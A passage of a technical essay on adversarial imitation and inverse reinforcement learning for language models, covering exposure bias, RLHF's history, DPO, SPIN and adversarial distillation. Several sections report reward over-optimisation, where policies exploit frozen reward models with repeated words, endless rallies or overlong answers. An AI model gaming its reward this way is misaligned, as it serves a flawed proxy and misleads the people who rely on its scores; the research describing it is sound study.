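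Computing Z is another obstacle, since it is a sum over all possible texts. The discriminator therefore compares single tokens. Given a prefix from the training data, it has to distinguish the writer's next token from the model's, so Z becomes a sum over the vocabulary. For texts of N tokens, pushing the advantage below ε takes at most 2L/(Nε²) rounds, where L is the starting loss per text. With 100 tokens, a loss of 3 per token and ε = 0.1, the bound is 600 rounds. After 600 rounds, the final model would have to run all 600 discriminators, so the algorithm is more useful for proving the connection than for training models.

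The efficient version also doesn't address exposure bias. All its prefixes come from real text, so it never tests whether a discriminator could detect the model's output when the prefix contains the model's own errors. The loss it lowers is measured on the training data, so a discriminator that had merely memorised the training texts would count as successful, and incorporating it into the model would make the model memorise them as well.

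### Does error really grow with the square of the length?

Exposure bias was the main reason to expect more from adversarial imitation than from likelihood training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the classic bound of T²ε mistakes is often too pessimistic for models trained on the logarithmic loss, which is the loss language models use. For a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove with probability at least 1 − δ that

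shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a text can receive, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The bound does not explicitly include the length T. If every token can receive one unit of reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with length, not quadratically.

The improvement comes from counting texts that contain mistakes instead of counting wrong tokens. Suppose a model copies the demonstrator perfectly on 99 prompts out of 100 and gets every token wrong on the other one. Its error rate per token is 0.01, so for texts of 100 tokens the old bound is 100 mistakes per text, while the actual average is 1. Until the model first deviates, its prefix is the same as the demonstrator's, so the chance that it deviates somewhere is the same whether it is given its own prefixes or the demonstrator's.

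The result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can represent. The bound is independent of T only if the policy also shares its parameters across positions, as transformers do. Under these conditions, no imitation method can do better in general, even one that can ask the expert what to do in any situation. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found that the shortfall, relative to the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified language experiments, it was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear.

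A person may continue the same text in different ways. When demonstrators are this variable and rewards come at every token, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the text's length. But this limit holds for every imitation method, so replacing likelihood training with adversarial training would not remove it.

Swamy and colleagues question exposure bias on different grounds. A robot that stumbles can learn to regain its balance by practicing in the situations its own actions lead to. A language model has less to learn from such practice because it can only append tokens. It can follow a bad sentence with a correction, but it can't delete the sentence.

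### When the model is too weak to fit the data

All these results weaken when no available model matches the demonstrator. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that next-token prediction can then do worse than the best available model by a factor that grows with sequence length. It also finds that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

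The choice of objective also matters when the model is weak. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages as evenly spread between 0 and some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower value gives that person a probability of zero. The fitted model then puts about 17 percent of people above the age of 100, which any discriminator would detect.

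The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a demonstrator answers a prompt with each of two good answers 49.5 percent of the time and with a bad answer 1 percent of the time. The model is so limited that it can learn only a uniform distribution, which assigns each answer a probability of one third, or a narrow one, which assigns 0.98 to one good answer and 0.01 to each of the other two answers.

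| Distance from the data (lower is better) | Uniform model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (likelihood training) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL (AIRL) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Likelihood training favors the uniform model, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. Lowering the temperature can't help, because all three answers are equally probable. Reverse KL favors the narrow model, which gives the bad answer only 1 percent of the time but almost never gives one of the two good answers. A user who wants one good answer would prefer the narrow model. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that choice, though, because GAIL's measure also favors the uniform model here.

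A slightly more capable model could represent the data exactly, and then every measure would be zero. This argument for an adversary therefore weakens as models grow. It should have been strongest for the small generators of 2016 to 2019, but even there adversarial training did not beat likelihood training.

### When judging is easier than writing

The equivalence also assumed that the reward could be any function. The traditional argument for IRL assumes the opposite, that the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces. In chess, the definition of winning is short, but a policy that wins is very complicated. A learner that looks for a simple reward first, and then for a policy that maximises it, has far fewer policies to consider.

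Swamy and colleagues apply this idea to a puzzle about preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs with a label for the better one. Developers can train the policy on the pairs directly, or train a reward model on them and use it to score new samples from the policy. The second method usually works better in practice, although in theory it should have no advantage. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

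They reproduced the difference on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods. For each post, the policy wrote 25 summaries, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the amount of preference data changed.

The evidence did not support several explanations well, including the idea that the gain came simply from extra samples, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results. The researchers favor the explanation that judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one, and that networks learn simpler functions from less data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models that scored the whole summary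 at once also predicted held-out preferences better than models whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, the form of reward that likelihood training provides.

They then tried two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. The lead shrank to about 1 point when summaries were only two words long. It vanished when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

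These experiments used comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. If they are right, a separately learned reward can help even when the model is large enough to fit the data. The benefit should disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the policy everywhere. The argument is therefore more relevant to fine-tuning on a small set of good answers than to pretraining.

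### An IRL term without an adversary

Getting some benefit from IRL does not require a discriminator. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds an IRL term to the ordinary loss. The method, a version of an algorithm called IQ-Learn, minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ · (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²,

averaged over the demonstrations. The expression in brackets is the reward that the model's logits imply for the token, as in Li and colleagues' formula but with a discount factor. Likelihood training leaves V free to take any value at each prefix. The added term ties its values at neighbouring prefixes together, so the update for one token takes account of what follows. Setting λ to zero gives back likelihood training.

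The DeepMind team fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model, on tasks that included summarisation, school mathematics and translation. Accuracy and overlap scores improved slightly, and the outputs became noticeably more varied. IQ-Learn also resisted overfitting on the smallest subset of a news-summary dataset, where likelihood training got worse as it continued. But with PaLM 2, likelihood training did as well as IQ-Learn over part of the trade-off between performance and variety.

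IQ-Learn needs no samples from the model, which keeps it cheap compared with GAIL. The table gives the time per update in milliseconds.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL, without sampling | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling, which GAIL also needs | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

On the largest model, IQ-Learn takes about 30 percent longer than likelihood training, and GAIL with sampling takes about three times as long. The team got GAIL to train stably on T5 only by starting from a likelihood-trained model, and found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Adding the model's own samples to IQ-Learn made its output more varied but hardly improved its accuracy. The researchers attribute this to a language model's inability to undo its mistakes.

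Those samples did matter for the learned reward. The team generated answers to the validation prompts and measured the rank correlation between each answer's total reward and its task score (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). On summaries of Reddit posts, the correlation with word overlap was 0.64 for the reward from IQ-Learn with some of the model's own samples and −0.05 for the reward from likelihood training. The figures were 0.43 and −0.05 for translation, and 0.17 and at most 0.04 for mathematics.

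The near-zero figures are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that a likelihood-based reward can match trained reward models. The tests may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant for the prompt cancelled out, whereas the DeepMind team pooled answers to different prompts. But IQ-Learn's reward still tracked quality under the same pooling, so the IRL term and the model's own samples added something to the reward that likelihood training had not.

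## Why did learning from human comparisons win instead?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the usual way to train chatbots on a learned reward. People compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. OpenAI did most of the early work applying RLHF to language models, between 2019 and 2022, and none of its main papers from those years tested RLHF against adversarial imitation.

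### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They used three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by likelihood training. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
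2. The contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave them.

The reward model r turns scores into predicted choices by a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

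Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential form as the model of human comparisons, but it needs a trained sampler to estimate its denominator, Z. The comparison model's denominator has only two terms, one for each response, so fitting the reward is ordinary supervised learning, and a developer can finish it before policy training starts.

In the third step, the policy's reward for a text is

r(text) − β log(π(text)/ρ(text)),

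where ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, show what happens without it. In one test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

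### How RLHF differs from AIRL

| | AIRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations | Comparisons, usually after fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Meaning of a high reward | The demonstrator writes this more often than the policy does | People tend to prefer this |
| Reward during policy training | Keeps changing | Usually frozen |
| Best result | A policy that matches the demonstrator | A policy whose output people prefer to the demonstrator's |

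The last row follows from the second. Suppose a policy already imitates the demonstrator perfectly, writing "blue" 70 percent of the time and "grey" 30 percent. AIRL then gives both words a reward of zero, so further training doesn't change the policy. Now suppose that judges prefer "blue" to "grey" in 88 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry rule puts the reward for "blue" about 2 higher than the reward for "grey". The best policy multiplies each word's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the word's reward, and rescales. It therefore writes "blue" 94 percent of the time with β at 1, and 99 percent with β at 0.5.

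Optimising AIRL's learned reward without the entropy bonus would also go past imitation, but only towards whatever demonstrators write most often.

### The reasons Christiano and his colleagues gave

Paul Christiano worked on both approaches. In a 2016 paper, Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that a form of GAN training is the same algorithm as maximum-entropy IRL. They also argued that adversarial training might be worth its extra complexity even where likelihood training is possible, because IRL had learned some complex behaviours that direct imitation had not.

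A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* why they used comparisons. IRL and imitation need demonstrations, but people can't easily demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. The researchers wanted a method that worked for tasks where people can only recognise good behaviour, that non-experts could use, and that needed little feedback. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour.

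Their first reason is weaker for text, because people can write answers themselves. For text, the main argument is that comparisons cost less and require less skill. Choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker than writing a good one, and Sun and van der Schaar call it prohibitively expensive to collect ideal answers from users on a large scale.

Christiano gave a broader account in a later essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model to take actions that people rate highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered this impractical because human evaluations are expensive. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers would turn to its deeper problems.

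He also recalled that in mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype of RLHF for language with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI's first published success with text came two years later and used GPT-2, a large pretrained transformer. Comparing RLHF with the earlier text GANs therefore partly compares two generations of language model.

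### Why developers froze the reward model

The 2017 system was closer to an adversarial loop than its successors were. Its reward model kept learning from comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour while the policy trained. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these cope with a changing reward, and cited GAIL as an example of this.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training, which did badly. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same long rally forever. The paper concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy learns.

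Ziegler and colleagues kept this arrangement for summarisation. They trained the reward model at the start and then retrained it 19 times as the policy learned. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. For a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two arrangements worked about equally well.

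The team nevertheless recommended freezing the reward model during policy training in future. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all ran together, so a bug in any one broke the whole system, and the team could not easily work on one part alone. By the time they identified a careless labeler, that person's answers might already have influenced the reward. As a compromise, they proposed collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting more. Their results on summaries suggest that a permanently frozen reward model would have been worse.

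### Surpassing the demonstrations

Labelers preferred the Reddit summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, which are usually accurate and quick for a labeler to check. Its summaries were better than the human-written examples only by the labelers' standard, which the researchers did not share.

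Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting comparisons in batches and supervised the labelers much more closely. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. They preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65 percent of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

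Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that likelihood training teaches a model to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones. It also treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error. AIRL shares the first problem, since it aims to match the same demonstrations. The study's data also show how poorly log-probability can serve as a reward. On pairs of summaries from the RLHF model, log-probability under a likelihood-trained model agreed with people's choices no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62 percent of the time.

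This experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. The labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The likelihood-trained model learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

InstructGPT then showed the commercial value of learning from human comparisons. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in likelihood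 updates on pretraining text, much as LeakGAN and the 2017 dialogue model had mixed likelihood training into adversarial training.

Christiano later played down the commercial importance of RLHF, writing that imitation learning "works nearly as well". He meant ordinary training on good demonstrations, which was the closest competitor to RLHF and didn't need a discriminator either.

### What goes wrong with a frozen reward model

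A reward model is reliable only for texts like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces texts unlike those, and some of them score well without being good. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Researchers call this over-optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy far enough against an early reward model, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

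Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then trained policies on the smaller models and graded the results with the large one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

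R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't improve the true score at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early.

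If a developer collects all the comparisons in advance, the benefit of adding more grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, provided the policy is allowed to change enough to use them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. Their theory assumes that developers choose which texts to compare without using information about the rewards. Comparing outputs from a policy that has already improved breaks this assumption, which is one reason to collect new comparisons during training.

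### Retraining as half an adversarial loop

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true score is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. The peak score and the distance at which it occurs both become k times as large. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and the researchers warned that it must fail beyond some number of stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank with each round in simulations, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

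Retraining the reward model makes RLHF resemble adversarial imitation. The policy finds texts that the reward model overrates, people rank them low, and the next reward model gives them lower scores. Adversarial imitation retrains its discriminator for the same purpose. But people's preferences stay roughly the same from round to round, so each new reward model is another attempt to fit the same target. An ordinary discriminator has no fixed target, because its ideal output depends on the current policy.

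*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) adds an adversary to RLHF. The policy trains against the least favourable reward model that still fits the human comparisons reasonably well. That reward model scores the policy's outputs low and a baseline policy's outputs high, except where the comparisons indicate otherwise. If the baseline outputs are demonstrations, training this reward model is the reward step of IRL with an added term for the comparisons.

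### Is RLHF a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Sun and van der Schaar say that RLHF is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it infers a hidden objective from what people do. In RLHF, that behaviour is a labeler's choice between two answers. The Bradley–Terry model allows for imperfect labelers in the same way that maximum-entropy IRL allows for imperfect demonstrators. Christiano and colleagues also said that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative IRL, a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn from that person what the reward is.

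The case against counting learning from comparisons as IRL is that the data differ. IRL usually starts from people performing the task, and Christiano and colleagues presented it as the alternative to their approach for that reason. Sun and van der Schaar's own table of problem settings lists learning from preferences separately from IRL. The distinction matters in practice because comparisons identify worse answers as well as better ones, which demonstrations don't. If IRL is defined broadly enough to include learning from comparisons, it did become standard for language models, and only the versions that learn from demonstrations did not.

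### Simpler recipes

Later methods removed still more of the machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy under RLHF is proportional to ρ exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(text) = β log(π(text)/ρ(text)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling any text during training. In the original experiments, DPO matched or beat RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Sun and van der Schaar cite later work in which carefully tuned reinforcement learning with a separate reward model outperformed DPO. DPO can also over-optimise, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment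 Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods well.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward with a verifiable one, which comes from an automatic check. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and argue that such rewards let a model discover ways of reasoning it would not learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. An automatic check doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so it needs no retraining, although a policy can still exploit a badly designed check. Some researchers have since combined these checks with a discriminator.

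Developers now usually combine pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences, and add verifiable rewards where a program can check the answers. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described post-training as typically learning a reward from preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as in DPO.

The published InstructGPT recipe has no adversarial imitation stage. The commercial models of 2025 and 2026 are harder to be sure about, because companies choose how much of their training to disclose. A public report that doesn't mention a discriminator is only weak evidence that the company doesn't use one, for example to filter data or to supply part of a reward.

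## Did pretrained models fix the problem?

The adversarial methods of 2016 to 2019 used very small networks, some with only 32 hidden units. Their discriminators started from random parameters, so they had to learn grammar before they could judge a sentence. Pretraining might therefore have removed the cause of the early failures. But it also greatly improves likelihood training, so a fair test has to give both methods the same pretrained model.

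### TextGAIL

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) tested adversarial training with two pretrained models. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model of similar size pretrained to fill in missing words. The generator first went through a round of likelihood training, and then the two were trained together.

Wu and colleagues also changed the training method. Their contrastive discriminator compares a generated text with a human-written text for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the generated one being human-written. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. At the start, 30 percent of the texts in each policy update were human-written and carried a fixed reward, and that share fell during training. They note that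 including these texts is close to mixing in a likelihood loss, as several earlier systems had done.

The baseline was the same GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning, tested over the same range of temperatures. TextGAIL had a clearly better trade-off between quality and variety on image captions, but not on news. Its advantage was more consistent on two tasks with an input: writing a sentence that uses three given words and ending a short story. Human judges saw a similar pattern.

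| | TextGAIL preferred | Likelihood training preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Pretraining alone did not make adversarial training stable. When Wu and colleagues put pretrained networks into SeqGAN's algorithm, training diverged and perplexity reached 140, compared with 15 for TextGAIL. TextGAIL also diverged without PPO, and its perplexity was 133 without the human-written texts.

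Pretraining the discriminator helped. On the three-word task, TextGAIL scored 16.2 on BLEU for word pairs with a pretrained discriminator and 15.1 with one that started from random parameters. Likelihood training scored 15.7, so TextGAIL's advantage in quality depended on pretraining the discriminator. The contrastive design mattered more, since the score fell to 13.7 with an ordinary discriminator that judged one text at a time.

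Wu and colleagues also tested the discriminator on its own as a reward. Given a story and two possible endings, it picked the sensible one 79.1 percent of the time. GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood scored 69.6 percent when it chose the more probable ending. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51.2 percent, barely better than guessing, so nearly all of the discriminator's accuracy above chance came from pretraining. The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative, because RoBERTa is a different network and may be better at judging stories.

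### A reward model trained only once

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) considered joint training too unstable and too expensive for large models. They trained the discriminator once and then kept it as a reward model. Their demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to prompts from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Sun and van der Schaar expected problems with the obvious approach of using the demonstrations as positive examples and the model's own answers as negative ones. GPT-4 and a small model differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as verb choice or formatting, and a classifier can separate the two by these mannerisms alone. In an adversarial loop, the policy would pick up the mannerisms and the next discriminator would have to rely on some other difference, whereas a frozen reward model keeps rewarding the same mannerisms.

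They therefore left the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They first fine-tuned the language model on the demonstrations, then used the fine-tuned model's answers as positives and the original model's answers as negatives. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network and share its quirks, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed. A high reward means that an answer goes further in the direction of that change.

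In theory, this reward adds no new information, because the ideal discriminator's score is the log of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability and the original model's, and both models can already compute their probabilities. Any gain has to come from the way a separate network generalises, which is also how Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of reward models trained on preferences.

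The experiments used GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. In the main comparison, the fine-tuned model wrote many answers and the reward model picked the best. The researchers did not train a policy on the reward for this comparison. With GPT-4 as the judge, the picked answers beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers by 68 percent to 18 percent on harmlessness and by 93 percent to 3 percent on helpfulness. That baseline is weak, because choosing among many answers helps with any reasonable reward.

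A better comparison is with a reward model trained on human preferences and used for the same task. The reward learned from demonstrations won on harmlessness, 42 percent to 23, and lost on helpfulness, 32 to 38, so it did about as well without any preference data. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the reward trained to score GPT-4's style of answer highly.

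### Playing against an earlier self

SPIN has no separate discriminator at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a fine-tuned model and repeat two steps:

1. The current model, π_old, writes an answer y' to each prompt in the fine-tuning data.
2. A new copy, π_new, trains to prefer the demonstration y to y'.

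The loss for each pair is

log(1 + exp(−λ · [log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y')/π_old(y'))])).

This is the loss from DPO, with the demonstration as the preferred answer. The log-ratio serves as the discriminator, since it is high for texts to which the new model assigns a higher probability than the old one does. The new model then becomes the old one for the next round, so the implied reward changes only between rounds.

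If training is perfect, each round multiplies a text's probability by (p/π_old)^(1/λ), where p is the demonstrator's probability and π_old is the policy's probability before the round, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the two-word example, with λ at 2, the policy's probability of "blue" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, then to 0.65, and approaches the demonstrator's 0.70. The policy can't surpass the demonstrator, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

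SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a leaderboard of six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. Fine-tuning for two more passes over the original data added less than one point, so the gain didn't come just from more training. After one round, SPIN also matched DPO training that used 62,000 additional comparisons, and after two rounds it did better. Swamy and colleagues proved that a variant of SPIN makes the same average updates as supervised fine-tuning, but their proof doesn't explain this gain.

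The SPIN paper describes its demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues. SPIN therefore trained a model to imitate a stronger language model, and the next work on discriminators began with the same task.

### Imitating a model that shows only its text

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Companies that sell access to their best models often return only text and hide the probabilities. In that case, the usual approach is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, called SeqKD.

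*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a discriminator jointly with the student. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score, and learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student writes eight answers per prompt and learns from their scores by GRPO. Training starts with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, during which the discriminator also trains, followed by two adversarial passes over about 200,000 prompts.

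GPT-4o marked each answer out of ten, along with a reference answer it had written itself. A model's score is its percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 on the main test set, which came from the same source as the training prompts.

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
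| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also did better on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. In a human evaluation, it won more than half of the comparisons with fine-tuning in almost every case.

The balance between the networks still mattered. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning. Using the classification loss from GANs and GAIL lowered the smallest student's score from 48.9 to 47.9, which removed most of the advantage.

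When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student was exploiting the fixed reward after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such collapse over thousands of steps of joint training. A changing reward had been a major source of trouble in the early text GANs, but here it prevented reward exploitation.

The baseline was tuned only lightly. Ye and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for both methods and, for each experiment, kept the checkpoint with the highest judge score. The largest GAD student also wrote longer answers, averaging 439 tokens, compared with 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to longer answers, some of the gain may come from length rather than better imitation.

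### Repeating the comparison

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained two of the same students again and used three other judges. Averaged over four test sets, GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points in all six combinations of student and judge. So the advantage is probably real, but its size depends a lot on the judge.

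They also tried to stabilize the discriminator. It was trained on the student's latest answers but not on earlier ones, so it could stop detecting mistakes that the student might make again. Replacing half of each discriminator batch with recent answers from earlier in training added 1.0 to 2.0 points. In one run, the discriminator did worse than chance once instead of six times. Peng and colleagues had used the same method in animation.

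In that run, GAD's discriminator could still tell the student's new answers from the teacher's about 89 percent of the time on average. If adversarial imitation had fully succeeded, the discriminator would have been right only half the time. So a student can score close to its teacher with a judge and still be easy to tell apart from it.

A simpler method then did just as well. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer per prompt from the untrained student, paired it with the teacher's answer, and ran DPO on the pairs after a brief warm-up. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Small differences mean little, because the researchers copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of running it again. Training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 on the same kind of hardware.

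SODA's result suggests that much of GAD's advantage came from showing the student its own bad answers, which doesn't require a discriminator. Collecting fresh answers partway through SODA training lowered one student's score from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they were collected. SODA attributes the drop to the student's newer answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. One likely reason a fixed set of bad answers works when a frozen discriminator fails is that DPO doesn't search for new outputs that exploit a reward model's errors.

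### When the teacher's probabilities are visible

In the worked example with two words, the ideal reward was the log of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the policy's. Ma and colleagues prove that GAD's ideal discriminator gives the same score, plus a constant for each prompt, which GRPO cancels out. The student can compute its own probability, so the discriminator is needed only to estimate the teacher's. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, a developer can calculate the reward by running the teacher over the student's text.

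The reward is exact for every token, whereas GAD's discriminator gives one estimated score to a whole answer. The reward also stays correct as the student changes, and the student still trains on its own prefixes. *White-box* distillation methods work this way.

The calculation is awkward when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. Ye and colleagues tested GAD in this setting, with Qwen as the teacher and Llama models as the students, and it beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons. People can't report the probability of each word they write, so the calculation is impossible when they are the demonstrators.

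### Forecasting what people say in meetings

In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial imitation to human demonstrations. They collected transcripts of 2,207 meetings, including council sessions and parliamentary committees, and wrote nearly 25,000 questions about what would happen next. The model reads a transcript up to some point, plus a question such as whether the group will reach a decision, and then writes what all the speakers say next.

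The policy had 7 billion parameters and the discriminator 3 billion. The discriminator learned to rank the real continuation above several from the current policy, and kept learning as the policy changed. Huang and colleagues chose a smaller discriminator partly to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

Human judges compared pairs of continuations from GLARE, supervised fine-tuning, SPIN, an untuned model and the real transcripts. They judged each pair on usefulness (how far a continuation advanced the question) and realism. GLARE's average win rate against the other four was 0.66 on usefulness and 0.70 on realism, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning. GLARE also scored higher than SPIN on both measures, but lower than the real transcripts. In one example, GLARE had a council postpone or withdraw a disputed item, while the real council split off the uncontested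 part and approved it.

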